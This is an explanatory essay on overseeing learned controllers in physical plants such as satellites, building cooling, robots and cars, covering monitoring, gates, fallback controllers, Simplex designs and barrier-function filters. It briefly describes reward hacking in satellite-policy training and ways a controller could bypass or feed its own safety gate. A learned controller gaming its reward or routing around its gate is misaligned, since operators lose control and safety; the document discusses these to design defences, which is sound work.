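# Overseeing learned controllers in physical systems: monitoring, interpretation and override

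## What is a learned controller, and what does overseeing it involve?

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly determines what the machine should do next. Thermostats and autopilots are controllers. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote the controller's rule by hand, such as opening the heating valve when the room drops below 20 °C. A learned controller is a program that commands physical equipment, such as a chiller, a robot arm, a car or an aircraft, using a rule learned from recorded data or by trial and error. Control engineers call the equipment the plant.

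Learned controllers are attractive where a good rule is hard to write, as in the cooling system of a large building. Its chillers, pumps and fans allow a huge number of combinations of settings, and the best combination depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how hard it is to write a rule that comes near the optimum in all conditions, so they trained a controller instead. The operator then gives up having a rule that someone can read. Overseeing a learned controller means making sure that people can still follow what it does, find out why, and take control away from it.

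### One control cycle

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg research satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the control loop that runs once every second while a neural network, the learned controller, steers the satellite. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite rotates about each of its three axes. An estimator, software that infers what no sensor measures directly, adds up those rates over time to work out which way the satellite points. The learned controller takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rates, the speeds of three reaction wheels and its own last command. About 38 milliseconds later, it outputs three torques. The reaction wheels are the actuators, the devices that turn a command into a physical effect. Each is a small flywheel, and when it speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.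 The gyroscope then measures the new rotation, and the next cycle begins.

Let x be the state, the quantities that determine how the plant will behave next (here orientation, rotation and wheel speeds). The sensors measure y = h(x) plus some error, the estimator turns y into a guess x̂, and the controller computes a command u = π(x̂). Physics then determines the next state from x, u and any outside disturbances. In the simplest case, training sets only π and does not change the instruments or the physics. Because u affects the next state, each new measurement partly reflects the controller's earlier commands.

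The guess x̂ is never quite x, a condition known as partial observation. InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its orientation, so in these experiments the orientation is calculated from gyroscope readings alone, beginning with a value the operators set. Sensors also lag. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual measure of this lag, the time constant, which is the time a sensor takes to show 63.2% of a sudden change. If the air temperature in a duct jumps, a thermometer with a time constant of one minute will still be off by more than a third of the jump a minute later.

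InnoCube's network commands its wheels fairly directly. In buildings, the learned program more often sends setpoints, target values for ordinary hand-written control loops.

### Three kinds of learned controller

The InnoCube network is a policy, a function that maps observations directly to commands. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program tries commands, a formula called the reward scores the results, and training shifts the policy towards commands that score well. The team trained the policy in a simulator, and the last round alone took over a billion steps. The reward was highest when the satellite pointed within about one degree of its target, lower while it was closing in, and negative when the error grew. The team also varied the simulated satellite's physical properties, including its moments of inertia by up to 15%, so that the policy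 would not depend on one exact set of values.

Other policies learn by imitation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot controller of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network (about five billion parameters) that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded movement, given the images and instruction at that moment. The basic formula has no term for whether the movement was a good idea, and the data include failed attempts and runs by earlier models as well as people's demonstrations. Annotators therefore grade the recordings from 1 to 5 and flag mistakes, and at run time the operators request grade 5 with no mistakes.

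The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues combines a learned predictor with a search over actions. Every five minutes it generates about 100,000 candidate settings, and the predictor estimates each one's energy use and 24 other quantities that the building's managers want kept within limits. The program discards candidates whose predicted values break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, though it sometimes tries another to learn from the result. Luo and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, which is fair because the predictor learns the effects of actions from experience. But they use a search to choose the command because they found it difficult to build a policy network whose outputs would respect every limit at once. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies a similar idea to a robot arm. The program searches for the action sequence whose predicted result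 is closest to a goal picture, the arm executes only the first action, and the search starts again from a new image.

A search leaves a prediction on record that an overseer can compare with what happened fifteen minutes later, whereas a plain policy leaves only the command. But searching takes more computing time. The planner in *PointWorld* (2026), another predictor for robot manipulation, typically needs a few seconds to produce one plan.

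### Why checking the network beforehand does not settle its safety

Engineers should examine these networks before switching them on, and they do, but reading a network reveals little about how it will behave. InnoCube's network is a file of about 105 kilobytes, tiny by current standards, yet no line in it states a rule such as "slow down near the limit". Engineers can learn more from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network's outputs stay within bounds over a whole range of inputs. But Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that verification has severe difficulty scaling to large networks, and a proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, which is often missing. They add that good benchmark results for a model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

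A learned controller can face too many possible states to test them all. The cooling controller works from 50 measurements. If each could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and trying one every five minutes would take some ten billion years. Most combinations never occur and neighbouring ones behave alike, so fewer tests are needed, but a month of operation still gives only about 10,000 examples. Average success rates can also hide large differences between tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, and found a mean success rate of 59% on tasks from its training, with 100% on taking meat off a grill.

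A predictor can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues found that their predictor was often accurate without using the proposed action at all. The old hand-written controller had nearly always done the same things, so the predictor could usually fit the historical data without taking the action into account. This made it close to useless for choosing between actions. The team noticed only because they built separate tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

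Conditions in the plant also change over time. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months and years, and a cleaning restores it at once. During the cooling experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that passes the controller's commands to the equipment. A test run in March therefore applies only to the plant as it was in March.

A test that measures the training objective cannot show that the objective was the right one. Luo and colleagues report that facility managers could easily say whether a given situation broke a limit, but found it very difficult to list all the limits in advance. Similarly, a policy trained by imitation may keep putting rubbish in the bin, as the people in its recordings always did, even when the instruction asks for the opposite. Ai and colleagues built tests of this kind, and π0.7 did much better on them than its predecessors.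 Some of the safety work therefore has to happen while the controller runs. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor, a gate on the commands and a simpler fallback controller.

### Monitor, interpret, override

Definitions of human oversight differ mainly in length. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, also lists guiding the system and deactivating it safely, but the first three tasks already include these.

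Monitoring means reading signals about the plant or the controller and judging whether operation may continue. Good monitoring draws on more than one channel. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as its example, where the AI only advises. Human controllers follow its conflict alerts but also compare them with flight strips and alerts from ground staff, and a discrepancy may reveal an error in the AI system.

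Interpreting a signal means working out why it looks the way it does. Two episodes on the satellite InnoCube show why this is a separate task. On 15 December 2025, the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump was a measurement error and called for no action. A week earlier, another wheel had also shown sudden spikes, but that wheel really had failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and the satellite took longer to settle. Someone looking only at wheel speeds could easily have confused the two.

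Overriding a controller means taking authority away from it, by changing a command, blocking it or switching the controller off. This requires a safe fallback. The InnoCube satellite can stop issuing commands because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles, but an aircraft in flight has no such idle state. A building can return to its old hand-written controller.

### Where a person can stand

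A person can set limits before operation starts, approve actions one by one, watch and intervene, or review the record afterwards. The common phrase "human in the loop" doesn't clearly distinguish some of these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several traditions, among them aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. These two roles make different demands on time.

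The speed of the loop largely determines which positions are available. The flight control intervals below are typical engineering values, and the last column is a judgement based on the timings.

| System | Time between commands or decisions | Positions open to a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising loop of an aircraft or drone | A few to a few tens of milliseconds | Limits, review; watching only for slower changes such as height | Typical range |
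| Robots running π0.7 | A command every 20 or 50 ms; a new batch of movements every 0.3 to 1.25 s | Limits, watching, review; approval only of whole subtasks | Ai and colleagues |
| Robot arm with a search-based planner | A few seconds for one plan | All four, if the arm waits for approval of the plan | *PointWorld* |
| InnoCube | 1 second | Limits, review; watching only during radio contact | Djebko and colleagues |
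| Building cooling | 5 minutes | All four | Luo and colleagues |

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that real-time monitoring of highly autonomous systems is impossible because they typically outpace human reactions. That seems too strong as a general claim. Nobody can approve fifty motor commands a second, but a person can approve a task such as "open the fridge door" and leave the movements to the robot. π0.7 accepts spoken coaching at that level.

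The speed of the plant matters as much as the speed of the controller. Under InnoCube's limits, a wheel given the largest permitted command takes 15 seconds to go from rest to its top allowed speed of 1,500 rpm. An operator watching live might react within that time. But radio contact lasted 12 minutes at most, and later experiments ran unsupervised for up to 15 minutes, so they had to rely on the limits instead of an operator. Reviewing the controller's behavior afterward was also limited, because the satellite recorded telemetry every two seconds while the controller acted every second.

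For slow controllers, the obstacle is human attention. Someone approving every action of the cooling controller would have to review 288 decisions a day, each covering a dozen settings and nearly all unremarkable. The cooling team instead regularly compared the controller's choices with those of the hand-written controller. That is how they discovered that some of their own limits were too tight.

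### Four sources of trouble

Most failures fall into four categories: unfamiliar conditions, a wrong objective, faulty sensors or actuators, and instrument readings that stay within limits when the plant itself does not. These categories overlap, and one incident can involve several.

Unfamiliar conditions are those that the training data did not cover. A controller can still cope with them, as InnoCube's policy did with unresponsive wheels, which its simulator had not modelled. Search can make failure more likely, because it may favour the actions whose outcomes the predictor overestimates. *Back on Track* (2026) reduces this problem in a robot planner, but does not remove it, by searching only near the actions that the robot's usual policy proposes.

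A wrong objective rewards something other than what the designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well through behaviour the designers did not intend. After Djebko and colleagues strengthened the penalty on fast rotation, they added a penalty on abrupt changes of command to keep training from producing a policy that switches the wheels from one extreme to the other.

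Faulty sensors and actuators are the familiar engineering problem. In the cooling plants, some sensors stuck at one value and others gave physically impossible readings. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to any commands for up to 20 seconds after power-up.

The last problem is harder to notice because it may not trigger any alarm. The controller applies a limit such as "supply water no warmer than 7 °C" to a thermometer's reading. Luo and colleagues compared thermometers at the chiller outlet and in the common pipe, which should agree when one chiller runs, and found that their readings had drifted apart. Even perfectly calibrated thermometers may differ because they are in different places. A controller that saves energy by running close to a limit will then keep the reading just within it while water elsewhere in the pipe is too warm.

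Ground tests of InnoCube provide a rough estimate of how large such a gap can get. The gyroscope's constant error varied by about 0.02 degrees per second on one axis. The team corrected for such errors and claimed accuracy only relative to the gyroscope. Uncorrected, an error that size would turn the satellite more than a degree off target within a minute, and the telemetry would still show it pointing correctly.

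## How can sensing, decision and actuation be separated?

In the simplest control loop, one set of sensors feeds one program, which drives the actuators directly. An overseer who relies on the same sensors is subject to their errors, as with InnoCube's gyroscope. Engineers separate a loop by dividing it among components so that if one develops a fault or is changed, the others can still detect this and respond.

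### Proposing an action and carrying it out

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes five stages: someone or something proposes an action, someone authorises it, a component issues a command, the command reaches a boundary that can accept or refuse it, and the physical change happens or does not. Suppose a learned controller in a chemical plant proposes opening a valve from 60% to 80%. Even if a supervisor has approved the proposal, the gate (the component between the controller and the actuators) can refuse the command, and the valve then stays at 60%. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated plans, calls this split "proposal–authority separation". It traces the idea to Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a more capable one.

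Control engineers write the separation as a function that turns the controller's output into the signal sent to the actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the output u_des, the desired input, and the signal u_act. A gate between the controller and the actuators computes u_act from u_des and the plant's state x. It must keep the plant within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, keep u_act close to u_des. When nothing is wrong, the two are equal. The gate does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the gate again. The controller can even be a human pilot, as with Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

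Separation fails if the controller has a second path to the actuators. Wu and colleagues call a boundary non-bypassable if there is at least one feasible way for the action to happen and every feasible way passes through the boundary. This condition is demanding because it covers maintenance ports, debugging interfaces, software updates and recovery procedures. For example, a gate on the network between a robot arm's planner and its motor drives can be bypassed if the planner's computer can also write to the drives through a diagnostic port. Mathematical proofs of safety usually assume that no such port exists.

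A gate can also provide no separation even when it sits on the only path. Wu and colleagues list four ways this can happen: whoever controls the upstream component can alter the gate's rule, supply all the inputs it accepts, disable it, or route around it. In a physical system, the inputs are easy to overlook. If a gate enforces a speed limit using a speed calculated by the learned controller's own software, the controller is in effect approving its own commands.

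Wu and colleagues therefore count trust domains instead of components. A trust domain is everything that one party can change or one break-in can reach, so two computers with the same administrator belong to a single domain. In an analysis of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route to a protected action needed five domains to cooperate, but a route that began by replacing a certificate needed only three. A diagram of normal operation would have shown only the five-domain route. They worked from descriptions of the protocol and leave open whether anyone could bypass the deployed system.

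Designers sometimes deliberately let the controller override the gate, because gates tend to be simpler and more cautious than the controllers behind them. A car's gate might keep a wide margin around obstacles and stop the car from entering an alley it would just fit through. If the controller can mark such cases as safe and proceed, a faulty controller can mark anything as safe. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, but a learned controller in the pilot's place should not be able to do either.

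### What each component may read, write and change

The table below applies these rules to a complete loop. Small systems may merge some rows, but each merger removes some protection.

| Component | May read | May write | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for control | The plant | Measurements to the estimator, controller, monitor and log | Maintenance staff |
| Sensors for safety | The plant, through their own wiring and power supply | Measurements to the monitor, gate, fallback controller and log | Safety engineers |
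| Estimator | Sensors for control | State estimate to the controller, monitor and log | Control team |
| Learned controller | State estimate, sensors for control, goals | Proposed commands to the gate; predictions and confidence to the monitor and log | Control team, through retraining |
| Monitor | Sensors for safety; for comparison, everything the controller reads and writes | Verdict to the gate, alarms to the operator, entries to the log | Safety engineers |
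| Gate | Proposed commands, fallback commands, the monitor's verdict, sensors for safety | Commands to the actuators, entries to the log | Safety engineers, after independent review |
| Fallback controller | Sensors for safety | Commands to the gate, entries to the log | Safety engineers |
| Actuators | The gate's commands and the operator's switch | Physical effect on the plant; position reports to the monitor and log | Maintenance staff |
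| Operator's switch | The operator's action | A stop signal directly to the actuators; notice to the gate and log | Safety engineers |
| Log | Messages from every component | New entries only | Nobody may edit entries; someone outside the control team runs the storage |

The monitor may treat the controller's low confidence as a reason to stop, but it should never treat high confidence as sufficient reason to continue, because a network can report high confidence and still be wrong in conditions absent from its training data. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), which describes a company's system for engineering and operations, similarly accepts a model's confidence as evidence of uncertainty but not as an independent check.

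Designers can exempt the operator's switch from the no-bypass rule and let it reach the actuators without passing through the gate. They can do this because the switch can do only one thing, such as cutting the power or closing a valve, and because it has to work when the gate has failed. Where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft, the switch has to hand control to a person or to the fallback controller instead, and that needs a working path to the actuators.

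The gate should come after the last program that can alter a command. If it stood directly behind the cooling controller, a bug in the software that carries commands to the equipment could still change an approved setpoint. But a single late gate can miss a foolish route, because the route reaches it as thousands of motor commands that each look harmless. Hobbs and colleagues describe drones with a separate check at each level, from stabilising the aircraft to planning the mission, so that one of the checks can reject a bad waypoint before it becomes motor commands.

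Wu and colleagues treat control over the log as a separate power. Someone who can delete entries can remove the record of who opened a valve, even though deleting entries cannot open one. The designers of Auto GCAS required it to record data about every recovery. A log can also influence later actions if a system uses it as an input. Engineers often retrain learned controllers on logged operation, so a false entry can affect how the next version behaves.

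### Precedents in plants, aircraft, cars and computers

Chemical plants usually have a basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets, and a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a trip point. The safety system typically has its own sensors, logic and valves. The first edition of the international standard for such systems, IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), required the control system to be separate enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the plant qualified the control system to the same standard. Where one system ran both safety and other functions, the independence requirement also covered programming access, so that someone editing a non-safety function could not cause a dangerous failure. The standard also called for a manual stop, such as a push button, independent of the safety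 system's computer.

IEC also required plants to assume that a control system nobody has qualified reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, and noted that the system may itself start the accident. Under this rule, a plant could credit little risk reduction to the cooling controller's own screening of its candidate settings, however well the screening performed.

A later edition, adopted as a British standard in BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), has replaced the 2003 text but still requires separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) sorts plants by how far they separate control systems from safety systems. In the strictest arrangement, the two systems share no network, tools or hardware. Looser ones add a data link, then a common network and a common engineering workstation, and the loosest runs control and safety in the same logic unit. The association notes that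 engineers change control logic far more often than safety logic, and that in combined systems the same person may end up maintaining both. Retraining a learned controller every month would widen the difference in how often the two change.

Flight control computers often have two channels. The command channel calculates where the control surfaces should go and moves them there. The monitor channel does the calculation separately and disconnects the command channel if the two results differ by too much, and another computer takes over. This separates the calculation from the check on it, and manufacturers may have different teams write the two programs. The check does not help if both channels receive the same false airspeed, because they will then produce matching wrong results. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic trim function relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

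Comparing answers suits a calculation that has one right result, but two driving networks may steer around a parked van on different paths that are both safe. Developers of automated cars therefore use a doer/checker pattern. The doer plans a path, and the checker tests whether the path is acceptable, for example whether the car could still brake in time. The checker can be much simpler than the doer because it does not need to find the best path.

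The checker still has to locate obstacles, which usually takes another neural network. The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the usual detection networks combine two tasks, finding an object and naming its type. Avoiding a collision only requires detecting that something solid is there. A checker that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could stop the car for an overturned trailer without recognising it.

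A separation kernel, a tool from computer security, can separate programs that have to share a processor. This small piece of system software divides the computer into compartments and lets data pass only along listed channels. Designers want the components that guard these channels to check every message, be impossible to bypass, resist tampering, and be small enough to evaluate. The kernel can keep a crash in the controller's compartment from reaching the gate, but the controller and the gate both stop if the processor loses power.

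### How a shared cause defeats two channels

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent components at once. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail to see a hazard with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause, which occurs with probability 0.001 and disables both. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 for each, coincide by chance with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0011, or about eleven times the probability when failures are independent.

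In general, if each channel fails with probability p and a fraction β of its failures is shared, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term soon dominates. Adding a third channel with the same shared cause would leave the total at about 0.001, while reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would cut it to about 0.0002. A different kind of sensor is therefore often a better choice than another copy of the same one. The 10% is only an illustration. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a check based on a learned model's own judgement shares all of the model's blind spots, and that identical copies of a program have identical faults, but they give no measured rate.

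A monitor and a learned controller can fail together if they share a camera, an image encoder or training data. Dirt on a shared camera's lens obscures the view of both. Problems with a shared encoder, the part of a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers, are harder to spot. The encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for an empty road and for a person in dark clothes at dusk. A monitor that reads only those numbers cannot tell the two scenes apart, however well its developers trained it. Shared training data can cause both to fail even when their cameras and networks are separate, because both networks will perform poorly in situations the data lacked.

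The failures can also coincide because some situations are hard for any network. Suppose low sun makes up 2% of driving time, and each of two separate networks misses a pedestrian 40% of the time in low sun and 0.2% of the time otherwise. Each network's average miss rate is then about 1%. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, both miss in about 0.32% of cases, which is 32 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their average rates. A test that reports only average error rates would not reveal this.

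Using different kinds of measurement helps keep sensing separate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace system in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images of the runway's centreline. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from that line. One adds up GPS velocities, another adds up accelerations from inertial sensors, and the third finds the painted line with conventional image processing. A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

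The demonstration consists of individual runs, so it gives no failure rates. The monitors are also not fully separate. The image-based estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial estimate starts from one of the other two, so one badly detected line could cause errors in all three. If the image-based monitor uses the same camera as the network, glare can affect both.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends guarding against such failures with different technologies, independent utilities, independent maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. Maintenance is easy to forget, but two different sensors will be wrong together if one technician calibrates both against the same faulty reference. IEC gives a similar example from process plants, where designers should ask whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

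### The case for a single network

An end-to-end network maps pixels straight to movements, without an intermediate description such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Its developers see this as an advantage. When a perception module passes a list of objects to a planning module, the planner loses any detail the list doesn't include, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone. Training the whole network together lets it keep any detail that improves the final movement. Separate modules are also hard to maintain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used different modules for pedestrians, other cars and traffic lights. The robotaxi company considers that approach unmaintainable at scale and now prefers a few large models.

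An end-to-end controller can still have a gate, even though these are good arguments against splitting the controller into many parts. The network outputs commands, and a gate with its own sensors can check them against limits on speed, force or distance. But an end-to-end design removes the chance to check how the controller interprets its surroundings. A robot that gently sets a hot pan on a plastic tray breaks no speed or force limit. To catch that mistake, the gate has to recognise pans and trays, which probably requires a second learned model and so brings back the common-cause problem. An end-to-end controller is therefore easiest to oversee where the hazards are simple physical ones.

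The evidence on how much separation reduces performance is limited. Grosvenor and colleagues claim that their design, which uses validated physics to determine whether a learned model's proposals are accepted, loses no accuracy. In their test on predicting collision risk between objects in orbit, a learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored highest of five methods, ahead of fully fine-tuned language models. In airflow simulation, their workflow raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74% on 100 cases with unfamiliar aircraft shapes. They also attribute to the rules layer 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulation captures the thin layer of air next to the surface. These are a company's own results in a preprint, and neither task involves controlling a machine from moment to moment. It is still unknown whether a robot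 that folds or grasps objects would lose skill if it had to pass through explicit intermediate states.

### Designs that restore a checkable boundary

Several recent designs keep the large network and add outputs that a checker can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers with no fixed meaning) but also produce explicit objects and a map of the lanes. Waymo can train the whole model as an end-to-end network and still check proposed paths against the explicit objects while the car drives. A separate validation layer then tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail.

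Waymo describes this validation layer as AI-based and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, so it is less simple than the classic checker. The model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, and if the validation layer relies on those signals, both may miss the same obstacle. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not report how often the two fail together. It also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes the company's head of onboard software on the risks of single end-to-end systems, and notes that a long and expensive race would reward Waymo's head start.

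NVIDIA runs two complete systems in parallel: an end-to-end network and a classical perception and planning system that it describes as safety-certified. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA, the network does the core driving while the classical system adds redundancy and guardrails. This goes further than adding explicit outputs to one model, because the classical system does its own perception and a flaw in the network's encoder need not affect it. Running both systems would not protect against a fault in a shared camera or power supply.

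Zheng and colleagues would define the boundary between the neural part and the rest of the system as a contract. A perception network would have to output a label such as "pedestrian" along with the evidence for it, how long the observation stays valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which the network is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, the network should output "unknown" instead of a guess. This is a research agenda, not a tested product, and the network's uncertainty estimates can still be wrong. But a gate can slow the car down when it receives "unknown", while a wrong label gives it no signal to do so.

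## When should control be taken away from the learned controller?

A gate should intervene early enough to prevent an accident, but not so early that it sacrifices the performance the operator installed the learned controller to get. The right moment is easiest to work out when the plant's true state is known, though it takes some care even then. Real monitors have only measurements, which can be wrong or falsified.

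### The last moment at which the fallback still works

Take a car heading for a wall, with a fallback controller that simply brakes as hard as it can. The safe set consists of the states that break no safety limit, here every state in which the car has not touched the wall. The gate cannot wait for the car to leave this set. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. The gate has to watch the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant in the safe set. (Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for this smaller set and "constraint set" for the larger one.)

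A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 10 m, so the car is in the recoverable set if the wall is at least 10 m away. The set depends on the fallback as well as on the car. Worn brakes shrink it, and a fallback that could also steer around the wall would enlarge it.

The Simplex architecture, the backup design mentioned earlier, applies this idea. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The gate can still execute the command safely if the resulting state stays within the region that a simple, verified controller can handle. It rejects any command that might lead outside that region and allows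 the rest, even though they may be incorrect.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for machines that use large pretrained models.

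The 10 m figure assumes that the car brakes at once. But the switch takes time, and the learned controller is still driving until it finishes. Nobody has verified that controller, so the calculation has to allow for the worst it can do. Suppose the switch takes 0.5 s and the worst case is acceleration at 2 m/s². In that time the car covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. Stopping from 11 m/s takes another 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m. The gate has to start the switch when the wall is still 17.35 m away. If it started the switch at 10 m, the car could hit the wall at about 8.6 m/s.

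With a delay τ and a worst-case acceleration a, the distance is

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

For the same car, increasing the delay from 0.1 s to 1 s increases the distance from 11.4 m to 25.4 m.

A gate between the controller and the actuators can check each command instead of assuming the worst possible one. Suppose the wall is 16 m away and each command lasts half a second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² and then stopping would take 17.35 m, so the gate refuses that command. Braking gently at 2 m/s² and then stopping would take 12.85 m, so the gate allows it. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lists three ways to make this check. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state could change in one time step, simulate the plant for one step, or, if the outcome is uncertain, compute every state the plant could reach in one step.

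Besides the separation described earlier, Sha requires the simple controller to run on time and to keep working under every fault the designers planned for. If a crash in the learned controller's program delayed the brake command by a second, the 17.35 m would not be enough.

### Correcting a command instead of switching

Switching replaces the learned controller's command completely. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. For the car, define

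h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at the edge. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains.

The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

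a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and v = 10 m/s, the filter behaves as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 15 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 25 m, the filter leaves the controller's commands unchanged if the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². At 15 m, it requires half of full braking. At the edge of the recoverable set, it requires full braking and never more, so the brakes can always provide the required force. If the controller keeps pushing against the limit, the margin loses 63% of its remaining value every second but never reaches zero.

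The choice of α determines how early and how hard the filter intervenes. With α = 2 per second, the filter would let the car hold its speed at 15 m but would have to brake harder later. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between a gradual response that begins early and an abrupt one closer to the boundary.

A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies the condition. Distance, h = d, fails for the car because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain acceleration, so the condition would not limit the command until it was too late. Subtracting the braking distance from d fixes this.

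When a controller issues several commands at once, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the combination closest to the proposal that satisfies the condition. The Robotarium, a robot laboratory that accepts programs from outside users over the internet, uses this kind of filter. Its staff cannot check every program in advance, so the filter changes the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

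Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with filtering in simulation, on a vehicle whose controller always demanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. Both methods kept the vehicle in roughly the same region. The filters intervened more smoothly and were slightly more cautious, because the α term takes effect before the vehicle reaches the boundary. In theory, a filter with a known barrier function does not need a fallback controller, but they recommend having one in case a disturbance pushes the plant to a state where the optimisation has no solution.

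### Where the recoverable set comes from

The car's recoverable set follows from a school physics formula. Most plants have no such formula, so engineers use four main methods to work out the recoverable set. The methods differ in how much of the work they do in advance.

| Method | Work before operation | Work during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Solve an equation over a grid of states | Look up the next state |
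| Control barrier function | Find h and prove that a suitable command always exists | Test the condition and correct the command |
| Shield | Build a finite model and remove the hopeless states | Look up which actions are allowed |
| Online prediction | Design a fallback and find some states that are safe for good | Simulate the fallback from the next state |

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which, whatever the controller does, some worst-case disturbance will drive the plant into the failure set within a given time. From any state outside the tube, the best possible fallback can avoid failure for that period. Simplex requires the states from which one particular fallback works, which may be fewer.

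The result is exact except for grid error, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the grid for the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A grid for six variables has a trillion, and one for the 16 variables of a detailed fighter aircraft model has 10³². *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) called direct application intractable in most cases, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) reports that the grid still limits the classical method to systems with few variables.

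Control barrier functions avoid the grid, but someone has to find h. Knowing the system's physics sometimes makes this easier. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a freely rotating spacecraft, whose kinetic energy stays constant if no torque acts on it. A cap on the energy is therefore easy to keep, because the controller can keep it by applying no torque. A cap on rotation speed is harder, since a tumbling body can speed up without any torque as the rotation shifts between its axes.

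Engineers can enforce the speed cap through a stricter energy cap, but this also rules out some speeds that the speed cap would allow. In one example, with moments of inertia of 12, 12 and 5 kg m², the energy cap that guarantees the speed limit allows only about 65% of that speed around the two heavier axes. The sets engineers find this way are often much smaller than the true recoverable set.

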